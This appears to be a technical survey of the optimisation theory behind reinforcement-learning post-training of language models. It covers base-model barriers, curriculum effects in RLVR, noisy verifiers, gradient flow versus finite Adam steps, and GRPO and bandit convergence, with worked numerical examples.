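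Mean-field theory allows the features to change. In the example, it corresponds to dividing the sum by m instead of √m. Raising z by 10 then requires each weight to move by about 5, five times its initial size. The theory follows the distribution of the weights across infinitely many neurons. *Global Optimality of Softmax Policy Gradient with Single Hidden Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Agazzi and Lu, 2020) analyses an objective with an entropy bonus. It proves that if the initial distribution is broad enough, any point where the distribution stops changing is globally optimal.

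Their result describes where training can end, but it does not give the number of steps this takes or any guarantee for a network of finite width. Their network has one hidden layer, so it can learn features of the input but, unlike a transformer, cannot build new features from learned ones.

### One set of weights for every token

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) gives explicit rates for a policy that uses the same weights at every position in a response. The logit of a next token v is w · φ(x, prefix, v), where φ is a frozen feature map whose output vectors have length at most 1. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a transformer.

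Each prompt has exactly one correct response, N tokens long, and only that response earns a reward. The main assumption is that some weight vector of norm 1 gives every correct next token a logit higher than any alternative's by at least a margin ρ, as long as the tokens before it are correct.

At each step, the algorithm samples a response from a behaviour policy, which can be a mixture of the base model and a uniform policy. It moves the weights w along ∇ log π(y | x) only if the response y is correct, so each update is a step of supervised training on a correct response. The loss for that step, −log π(y | x), is a sum of one cross-entropy per token and is convex in w, so the classical tangent inequality applies even though expected reward is non-concave. This is possible because the algorithm omits the importance weights that would make its average update equal to the gradient of expected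 reward.

Suppose the behaviour policy gives the correct response a probability of at least α on every prompt. With an adaptive learning rate, the policy then reaches an average error of ε within about

1 / (α ρ² ε) steps,

leaving out logarithmic factors. For α = 0.001, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this is a million steps. A second version of the algorithm keeps sampling from the behaviour policy whenever the trained model's own response is wrong. It needs only about 1,000 steps and 100,000 reward evaluations. Response length affects these numbers mainly through α.

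### The base-model barrier

A base model may have almost no chance of success on some prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe this with the likelihood quantile Q(ε). The base model gives the correct response a probability above Q(ε) on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Reaching an average error of ε takes about 1/(Q(ε)ρ²) reward evaluations, plus a smaller term. If the base model is no better than random, the number can rise to kᴺ/ρ², where k is the vocabulary size.

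For example, take a base model that gives the correct response a probability of at least 0.01 on 90% of prompts and guesses at random on the rest. Lowering the average error to 0.15 takes few evaluations, but lowering it to 0.05 can take a number exponential in N. The coverage number C would be extremely large in both cases because it averages over all prompts, including those on which the model guesses at random.

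If supervised training on n examples produced the base model, its error is about 1/(ρ²n). In the worst case, using outcome rewards to lower the error well below that level requires exponential resources. A better pretraining algorithm doesn't avoid this problem, because with too few examples to reach an error of ε by supervised training, any algorithm can produce a model for which the correct response is no more probable than a random string on a fraction ε of prompts.

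The barrier arises because correct samples are rare, not because the objective is non-concave. The lower bounds apply to every learner that can query the base model and the reward, including those that don't use gradients. The matching algorithm has a convex loss but is still slow because it must find a correct response before it can take a step.

Non-concavity weakens the result for ordinary REINFORCE, which samples from the policy it is training. The same argument then shows only that −p log p becomes small on average, where p is the probability of the correct response. This quantity is 0.010 at p = 0.99 and 0.007 at p = 0.001, so a small value can mean either that the model nearly always succeeds on a prompt or that it nearly always fails. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu can therefore guarantee a nearly perfect policy only on a share of prompts about equal to the base model's average success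 rate. If the base model succeeds 60% of the time on every prompt, the theorem guarantees near-certain success on about 60% of prompts, so expected reward might not rise at all.

Process rewards, which check the response after every token, remove the exponential growth in the number of evaluations. The algorithm can retry one token until it is right and then move on to the next, so the worst case falls from about kᴺ/ρ² evaluations to about Nk/ρ². With k = 32 and N = 128, kᴺ is about 5 × 10¹⁹² and Nk is 4,096. But the checker must recognise the single correct next token at every position, so it contains nearly as much information as a worked solution.

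A simulation with these values of k and N agrees with the theory. After pretraining, 4 of 32 prompt types had a success probability below 10⁻¹². REINFORCE with outcome rewards improved none of the four in 4,000 steps, while process rewards raised their average success probability.

The researchers also compared the language model Qwen3-8B-Base with its post-trained version, Qwen3-8B, on 500 mathematics problems, giving each model 64 attempts per problem. Post-training raised success rates on many problems, but neither model solved the hardest ones. This evidence is weaker, because a model with a success rate of 0.001 on a problem has a 94% chance of failing all 64 attempts. Most mathematics problems also have many acceptable solutions, so a correct response is less rare than in the theory.

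### Where the proofs need linear logits

The loss −log π(y | x) stops being convex once the trainable weights enter the logits non-linearly. At the saddle point of the earlier two-weight example, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and its gradient is zero. If the loss were convex, this point would be a global minimum, but the loss gets arbitrarily close to zero elsewhere.

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, state which of their results depend on linearity. They train a policy on preferences between pairs of its own responses, where the judge's preference probabilities may be wrong by up to a fixed amount. The worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to the average of |h|, where h is log(π/π₀) for one response minus log(π/π₀) for the other, and π₀ is the reference policy. This decomposition holds for any policy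 with well-defined likelihood ratios, including a neural network.

The convergence proof is less general. For a linear softmax policy, h is linear in the weights, so |h| is convex for every fixed pair of responses. The average of |h| over pairs drawn from the policy is still not convex, because changing the weights also changes which responses the policy produces. In an example with two responses and one weight θ, this average penalty is 0 at θ = 0, 0.393 at θ = 1 and 0.420 at θ = 2. If it were convex, its value at θ = 1 would be at most 0.210, the average of the other two.

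Li, Gaur and Aggarwal therefore prove weak convexity, which means that adding a large enough multiple of the squared length of the weights makes the function convex. Because h is linear, the second derivative of the pairwise term can't be negative, so their proof discards it. The proof then bounds the remaining terms using the maximum length of a feature vector and the size of the allowed region of weights.

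For a neural policy, the second derivative of h can be positive or negative, so the proof can't discard that term. Fixed features also no longer bound the derivatives of log π. Assuming that the network's first and second derivatives are bounded could repair this step. The repaired theorem would still guarantee only a nearly stationary point, because the original guarantees no more than that for a linear policy.

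Researchers who analyse small transformers avoid this problem by choosing symmetric tasks, in which training changes only a few numbers. They can then track those numbers directly, without a general inequality for the objective.

### A transformer that learns to follow a chain

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a task in which the prompt lists the links of two separate chains of n points each, followed by a starting point. The model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It writes one point at a time and stops when it reaches the end of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 if that is the right end. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can reliably answer in a single step.

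The theorems concern a transformer with one layer of attention without softmax. Training changes only the attention matrix. The value matrix, which determines what the model reads from each link, stays fixed. Before training, the model treats all points alike, moves forward along a chain slightly more often than backward, and switches chains with at least some fixed probability.

Theorem 2 applies when a share c of training prompts start within a constant distance of the end. Gradient flow then takes time at most on the order of n²/(cε²) to make every step go forward with probability at least 1 − ε. The result holds for all starting points, including ones much further from the end than those in training. The theorem also requires that training contain no prompts of intermediate difficulty, but Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute this condition to their proof technique, and training succeeded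 without it in their experiments.

If every training prompt instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the policy barely changes for a time exponential in n (Theorem 3). From that far away, the initial policy almost always jumps to an unrelated point along the way. By symmetry, it is then equally likely to finish at either end. Expected reward is therefore almost exactly one half, and small changes to the weights barely affect it.

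The reward variance in this flat region is about 1/4, so low variance does not cause the flatness. Correct answers are common here, but nearly all of them are right by luck, so rewarding them doesn't favour forward steps. When the start is near the end, a few forward steps are often enough, and the reward clearly favours them. Unlike in a tabular policy, the same attention weights control forward steps everywhere, so what the model learns on easy prompts also works on hard ones.

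Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations, in which computing one variable requires computing others first. They evaluated all models in the table on the same test, with problems of complexity 15.

| Complexity of training problems | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Easy problems clearly helped, as training on problems up to complexity 10 worked far better than training on the test distribution. The experiment supports the benefit of easy problems better than it supports the exponential barrier, because an accuracy of 52.9% is not a complete failure. Training on only very easy problems did not generalise to complexity 15.

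### Mixing short and long problems

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) study how the spacing between difficulty levels affects training. In their task, the model starts from one of d states and applies L transformations in order, writing down the state after each. The reward depends only on the final state. The states and transformations come from a mathematical group in which order matters, so applying the transformations in the wrong order usually gives the wrong answer.

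The transformer has one layer with ordinary softmax attention, followed by a frozen network that already performs any single transformation correctly. Training adjusts only the attention, which must learn which transformation to read at each step. REINFORCE provably learns this for problems up to a constant length. Beyond twice that length, the initial gradient is exponentially small in L, and the model does no better than guessing among the d states. Supervised training on the intermediate states succeeds for much longer problems.

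Symmetry reduces the trained matrix to two numbers, the attention score of the right transformation and the score shared by all the wrong ones. Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated state. Expected reward is approximately 1/d + Δᴸ, and the gradient divided by L is proportional to Δᴸ(1 − Δ). This matches the earlier example where one parameter controlled all the tokens of a response. The table gives Δᴸ(1 − Δ) for three lengths.

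| Δ | L = 5 | L = 15 | L = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

Short problems provide nearly all of the gradient at first. As training on them raises Δ, their gradient shrinks and the gradient from longer problems grows. The table slightly understates the difficulty of long problems, because the model's attention on them is spread over more transformations and their Δ lags behind that of short problems.

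Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that how training progresses depends on the ratio R between successive problem lengths in the training mixture. If R is a moderate constant, such as 2, longer problems begin to improve while shorter ones still provide a useful gradient. If R grows without limit as d increases, the short problems are almost perfectly solved before the next length begins to improve, which causes a long plateau. The moderate ratio shortens the total training time by a factor of at least about d^(B²/(B + R)), where the constant B measures how sharply the frozen network distinguishes its inputs. With B = 10 and R = 2, this factor is d^8.3, although both training times are polynomial in d.

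These results assume that the model already has every individual skill and that hard problems differ from easy ones only in length. Huang, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, hard problems may also require rarer skills or forms of reasoning such as planning and search.

Experiments tested the predictions on multiplication, using GRPO and rewarding only an exactly correct product. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, its accuracy on that length passed 90% within 100 steps. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. With a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, accuracy rose on one length after another. When the mixture contained only three, six and nine digits, accuracy plateaued for a long time after the model learned the shortest length, and the model never learned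 the longest.

GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt, so it may have failed on five digits because the model never produced a correct answer to learn from. The results also match the theorem only loosely, since going from three to six digits only doubles the length, which is a moderate ratio under the theorem. Long multiplication takes roughly four times as many steps when the number of digits doubles, which may explain the difference.

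The success of the full mixture is compatible with the base-model barrier because the barrier is a worst-case result that covers prompts whose answers reveal nothing about one another. Multiplication problems of different lengths require the same procedure, so practice on short ones can make correct answers to longer ones common enough for training to reinforce them.

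## Small learning rates, gradient flow and exact gradients

Many of the convergence theorems in the previous sections concern gradient flow along the exact gradient of expected reward J, which simplifies training in two separate ways. Gradient flow is the limit of training as the step size goes to zero, and the exact gradient averages over every possible response instead of a sample.

### What gradient flow makes easier

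Along gradient flow, the chain rule gives dJ/dt = ‖∇J‖², so J never decreases. A finite step can overshoot and lower J. For an L-smooth objective, the descent lemma guarantees that J increases only if the learning rate is below 2/L, and L is usually unknown for a large network.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) choose gradient flow because it makes the analysis tractable and removes sampling noise, isolating the effect of the reward. Their verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Gradient flow then never lowers the acceptance rate, but it can lower the rate of correct responses if the accepted wrong ones gain probability fast enough. In their experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, so the effect also occurs with finite steps and sampled gradients.

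### An equation for learning from a noisy verifier

Gradient flow sometimes reduces training to an equation with an explicit solution. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate*, derive one for GRPO with a verifier that makes random mistakes. Let p be the probability of a correct response. The verifier accepts a correct response with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, so the average reward is q = b + (a − b)p. If a single logit controls p, and time is measured so that the learning rate drops out,

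dp/dt = (a − b) · p²(1 − p)² / √(q(1 − q)).

The sign of Youden's index, a − b, determines whether p rises or falls. If the verifier accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones, p rises towards 1. If it accepts wrong ones more often, p falls towards 0. If a = b, p does not change.

With a perfect verifier, the quantity (2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p)) rises at a constant rate of 1/2, so p can be calculated at any time. Starting from p = 0.001, the success rate reaches one half after 63 units of time. The earlier GRPO figure of 32 was for two separate logits, which move the log-odds twice as fast. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the same increase takes about 390 units, because false acceptances keep the standard deviation of the reward at 0.3 or more, and dividing by it no longer speeds up GRPO much on the plateau.

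Rad and colleagues conclude that noise in the rewards changes the speed of learning but not its outcome, as long as Youden's index, a − b, is positive. They tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO to write Python code. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative.

The conclusion depends on every wrong response being equally likely to be accepted. In the setting Moya and colleagues study, particular wrong responses are always accepted. As the policy shifts towards them, b rises and Youden's index falls, so an index that is positive at the start doesn't guarantee success.

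### Whether the steps of a language model are small

Shang and colleagues justify gradient flow in the usual way, by noting that developers often train language models with small learning rates. Rates around 10⁻⁶ are common. But the learning rate measures the size of a step only for plain gradient ascent, and most recipes use Adam.

Because Adam rescales each weight's update by the size of recent gradients, every weight moves by about the learning rate when successive gradients agree, however small those gradients are. In a model with 7 billion weights, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ then gives a step of length

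√(7 × 10⁹) × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.08.

If the gradient has length 0.01, plain gradient ascent with the same learning rate takes a step of length 10⁻⁸, about eight million times shorter.

Adam also changes the path. In the two-response example with separate logits, plain gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.1 took about 5,000 steps to raise the success rate from 0.001 to one half. Adam needs about 35 because it moves each logit by about 0.1 per step. This speed-up applies when a prompt is trained alone, but not when a flat prompt shares a batch with prompts whose reward variance is high. Sampling noise also makes recent gradients larger, which shortens Adam's steps along the true gradient.

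Clipping does not guarantee small steps either. Many recipes use gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, but multiplying all gradients by the same number leaves Adam's updates unchanged. The limit therefore matters only for a gradient that is unusually long compared with recent ones. PPO's clipping applies to each token separately, so the probability of a whole response can still change a lot. If an update makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more probable, every token stays well within a typical limit of 20%, but the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more probable.

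Reusing a batch makes training less like gradient flow, which always follows the gradient at the current policy. If an optimiser makes four updates per batch, the last three use responses sampled from an earlier policy. Importance weights only partly correct for this mismatch once clipping takes effect.

A reported learning rate of 10⁻⁶ is therefore weak evidence that a run follows gradient flow. A better test would be to halve the learning rate, double the number of steps and check whether the model follows the same path.

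### From gradient flow to finite steps

Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, found that reducing the learning rate often changed the training path only slightly for simple networks under supervised training. They also proved a general bound on the distance between gradient flow and gradient steps.

The proof treats gradient steps as Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. Each step follows the gradient at its starting point in a straight line, while the true path bends. The error is larger when the gradient is large, when it changes quickly and when the learning rate is high. In maximisation, later steps shrink the error where the objective curves downward, because neighbouring paths move closer together there, and magnify it where the objective curves upward.

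Let m be the strongest upward curvature of J anywhere. If m is positive, gradient ascent stays within a distance ε of gradient flow up to time t provided that the learning rate is below a constant times

ε · m / (e^(mt) − 1).

The permitted learning rate therefore shrinks exponentially with training time t. For a concave objective it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, and for a strongly concave one it doesn't depend on t. Non-concavity thus makes the objective harder to maximise and gradient flow a less reliable guide to real training.

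In the two-response example, m is 0.19 and the climb from p = 0.001 to one half takes 506 units of time. The formula guarantees staying within 0.1 of gradient flow only if the learning rate is below 10⁻⁴³. A more detailed version of the theorem uses the curvature near the actual path instead of the worst curvature anywhere. The path spends most of its time on the plateau, where J is almost straight, so this version permits a learning rate of the order of 10⁻⁵. A learning rate of about 0.1 is actually small enough, so the bound can be extremely pessimistic even when gradient flow is an excellent approximation.

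Shang and colleagues correctly point out that the exponential formula extends their theorems to gradient ascent with a small learning rate. But the learning rate the formula permits may be far too small to use, because it falls exponentially with training time, and the theorems concern training times that grow without limit as the best response becomes rarer.

For deep networks, Elkabetz and Cohen prove that the curvature along the path is much more favourable than at arbitrary points, which explains why the approximation worked well in their experiments. But the result covers supervised training from weights close to zero, with activation functions such as the rectified linear unit. A pretrained language model's weights start far from zero, and reinforcement learning maximises a different objective.

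### The Gradient Gap

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, analyse finite steps directly. They consider right-or-wrong rewards and define the Gradient Gap as

g⁺ − g⁻,

where g⁺ is the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's correct responses and g⁻ is the average over its incorrect ones. The gap points in the direction that favours correct responses over incorrect ones. For a single prompt with success rate p, it is related to the policy gradient by

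∇J = p(1 − p)(g⁺ − g⁻).

The Gradient Gap leaves out the reward variance, p(1 − p), so its length in the two-response example is √2 at every success rate.

Suppose an update moves the parameters a distance s in some direction, and let μ be the component of the Gradient Gap in that direction. The log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), then change by sμ, with an error of at most

(L + 8G²)s².

Here G is the maximum length of the gradient ∇ log π(y | x), and L limits how fast this gradient changes with the parameters. If s is at most the smaller of μ/(2(L + 8G²)) and 1/(2√L), the error cancels at most half of the gain, so every step raises the log-odds by at least sμ/2. If μ also stays above a fixed positive value, a suitable constant step length makes the failure rate shrink geometrically.

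### How a long step can reduce success

A step can point in a good direction and still lower the success rate. Suppose all the wrong responses are equally likely, and an update raises the log-probability of half of them by 1 and lowers that of the other half by 1. The average change is zero, but the total probability of the wrong responses grows by a factor of (e + 1/e)/2, or about 1.54, before all probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The effect grows with the square of the step length, so it is negligible for small steps. Suk and Duan argue that language models are vulnerable to it because wrong responses are usually more varied than correct ones.

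They construct an example in which the success rate falls at every step and tends to zero, although μ is always positive. There is one right token and two wrong ones. Each update lowers the probability of whichever wrong token is currently more likely, but the step is so large that the other wrong token becomes the more likely one. Each update also slightly lowers the logit of the right token, so its probability gradually falls towards zero.

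When L is much smaller than G², the theorems locate the boundary between learning and collapse only to within a factor of 960, although the paper describes it as a sharp threshold. They guarantee convergence for step sizes up to μ/(16G²), and collapse in the example for constant step sizes of at least 60μ/G². More importantly, the example uses update directions chosen by hand, which keep lowering the right token's logit. Training on the policy gradient would not do this, so the theorem does not prove that REINFORCE or GRPO collapses above the threshold.

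### Response length and success rate

For responses made of tokens, Suk and Duan derive a more precise condition. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the safe step length is

μ(1 − p)/T,

where T is the typical number of tokens in a response. Responses that are ten times as long require steps one tenth as long, because small changes to each token add up. The dependence on length also appears in their collapse example, so it is not just an artefact of the upper bound.

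REINFORCE with a constant learning rate takes steps proportional to μp(1 − p), which shrink fast enough as p approaches 1 but don't adjust for response length. The paper's version of GRPO divides by the response length T and the reward's standard deviation, so its steps are proportional to μ√(p(1 − p))/T. These steps depend on length in the right way, which may explain why length normalisation stabilises training, but they shrink too slowly near p = 1. The ratio of GRPO's step size to the safe step size is 10 times larger at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, and 100 times larger at p = 0.9999.

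Suk and Duan suggest that this may be why success rates sometimes stop rising before they reach 100%. Their theorem doesn't prove it, because the factor 1 − p appears only in a sufficient condition for convergence, and training may still converge when that condition isn't met.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems: the grade-school set GSM8K and the harder DeepScaleR and DAPO-17k. At each step they estimated μ from the GRPO gradient, and they compared accuracy with the running total of μ times the step length. In all three runs, accuracy rose with this total roughly as the theory predicts.

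This is a weak test of the theory. In any run with reasonably short steps, the total is the first-order estimate of the change in log-odds, so it should track accuracy. The comparison doesn't test the threshold, which would require runs with different learning rates, including some above the predicted limit.

### What changes when gradients come from samples

The exact gradient includes the contribution of every possible success, however rare, but a sampled batch often contains no successes. If the success rate is p, a batch of N responses contains no success with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.001 and N = 64, this is about 94%, so the first success appears on average in about the sixteenth batch.

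For plain REINFORCE, the rare useful batches make up for the empty ones, because the sampled gradient equals the exact gradient on average. Sampling adds noise but does not shrink the average update from a given policy.

GRPO is different because it divides by the standard deviation of the sampled group instead of the true one. With groups of 16 responses and very rare successes, almost every group that produces an update contains exactly one success. The division therefore multiplies the update by about the same number however rare successes are, and the average update is about 3.9 times that of REINFORCE. Dividing by the true standard deviation would make it 1/√p times that of REINFORCE, where p is the success rate, or 1,000 times for a success rate of one in a million. The idealised flow from an earlier section took 1,000 units of time to climb from that success rate to one half, but with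 groups of 16 the climb takes about 130,000. Most of GRPO's theoretical advantage on a deep plateau therefore depends on exact gradients.

Klein and colleagues show how much weaker a guarantee can become when sampled gradients replace exact ones. Their proof uses batches large enough to keep the sampled path close to the exact one with high probability. For a single decision between two responses, with a uniform start and a target gap of 0.1, their theorem requires 400 steps with exact gradients. With sampled gradients and a permitted failure probability of 0.1, it requires about 70 million steps, each with a batch of about 10²⁷ responses. Klein and colleagues call their sampled bounds "far from tight and irrelevant for practical implementations".

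### Faster updates can settle on the wrong response

Sampling can also change which algorithm is best. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares three updates for a tabular policy making a single decision. One, the normalised gradient, divides the gradient by its length so that every step is equally long.

| Update | With exact gradients | With sampled gradients |
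|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax gradient | Gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t | Converges to the best response in probability |
| Natural policy gradient | Gap shrinks geometrically | Can settle on any response |
| Normalised gradient | Gap shrinks geometrically | Can settle on any response |

In this version of natural policy gradient, each step samples one response and raises its logit by the learning rate times its reward divided by its probability. All rewards are positive and there is no baseline. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0.5, the policy starts uniform and the learning rate is 1. If the first sample is the worse response, its logit rises by 1 and its probability becomes 0.73. Sampling it again raises its probability to 0.84, and a third time to 0.91. The better response becomes less likely so quickly that the policy never samples it in about 24% of runs.

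The plain softmax gradient avoids this trap because its updates shrink as one response becomes dominant, though the same small gradients also create plateaus. When the policy samples a response with probability π(y), that response's logit rises in proportion to 1 − π(y). Even if the policy sampled the same response at every step, the combined probability of the others would fall no faster than in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the policy is certain to sample something else eventually.

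Mei and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. If an algorithm learns only from its own samples and has no outside information about which response is best, it can't both converge faster than 1/t and be guaranteed to reach the best response. They propose training several independent copies and keeping the best, since the copies are unlikely to all settle on a wrong response.

The failure of the natural gradient doesn't transfer directly to GRPO. It occurs because a mediocre response earns a positive reward each time the policy samples it. In GRPO, a group of identical responses causes no update, so the policy can still stop learning, but such groups don't make it more likely to repeat the response.

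### Sampled gradients at large learning rates

*Small steps no more* uses the same protection to prove that the plain softmax gradient converges at any constant learning rate. This protection ensures that at least two responses appear infinitely often, and the average effect of the updates then eventually outweighs their noise.

"Eventually" can mean a long time. The researchers simulated a choice among four responses with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. An earlier theorem would have required a learning rate below about 0.00007. They used rates from 1 to 1,000, with ten runs of a million steps at each rate.

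| Learning rate | Runs still far from the best response after a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 1 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 10 |

At the highest learning rates, most runs converged even faster than at lower ones. In the rest, the policy put nearly all its probability on an inferior response early on and then hardly changed.

The theorem also assumes that no two responses have the same average reward. Right-or-wrong rewards violate it whenever there are more than two responses. The researchers expect the result to hold without this assumption but do not prove it. Lin and colleagues show that convergence at any constant learning rate also holds for linear softmax policies whose features satisfy conditions similar to those in an earlier section.

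Neither result shows which learning rates avoid a long delay. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, addresses this by adding random noise to gradient flow. He measures regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best response from the start. Let Δ be the difference in average reward between the two best responses. With two responses, a learning rate slightly below Δ keeps regret close to the minimum. With more responses, his guarantee requires a rate of about Δ² divided by the logarithm of the number of steps. If Δ is 0.01, having more than two responses lowers the limit from 0.01 to less than 0.0001.

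Lattimore also constructs a problem in which learning rates above the order of Δ² fail. Two responses are nearly equally good and all the others are much worse. As the bad responses lose probability, the two good ones gain it, and noise determines which gains more. By the time the bad responses have almost no probability, one of the good ones has nearly all of it. If that is the slightly worse one, the policy keeps earning about Δ less per step than the best response would, for a very long time.

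This is compatible with convergence at any constant learning rate, because the delay is proved only up to a time exponential in the number of responses and may end after that. A longer proved delay requires more bad responses. The earlier example of coverage collapse also relied on many worthless responses, but its near-best response was more likely than the best one from the start. Here the two good responses start out equally likely, and noise alone can make the worse one more likely.

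Lattimore's continuous model includes noise in the rewards but not the randomness from sampling responses. A program that checks answers usually gives the same response the same reward each time, so the example doesn't carry over directly to verifiable rewards. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), he proves a similar guarantee for discrete steps with sampled responses, again with a learning rate that must shrink with the square of the smallest reward difference. The proof that larger rates can fail covers only the continuous model.
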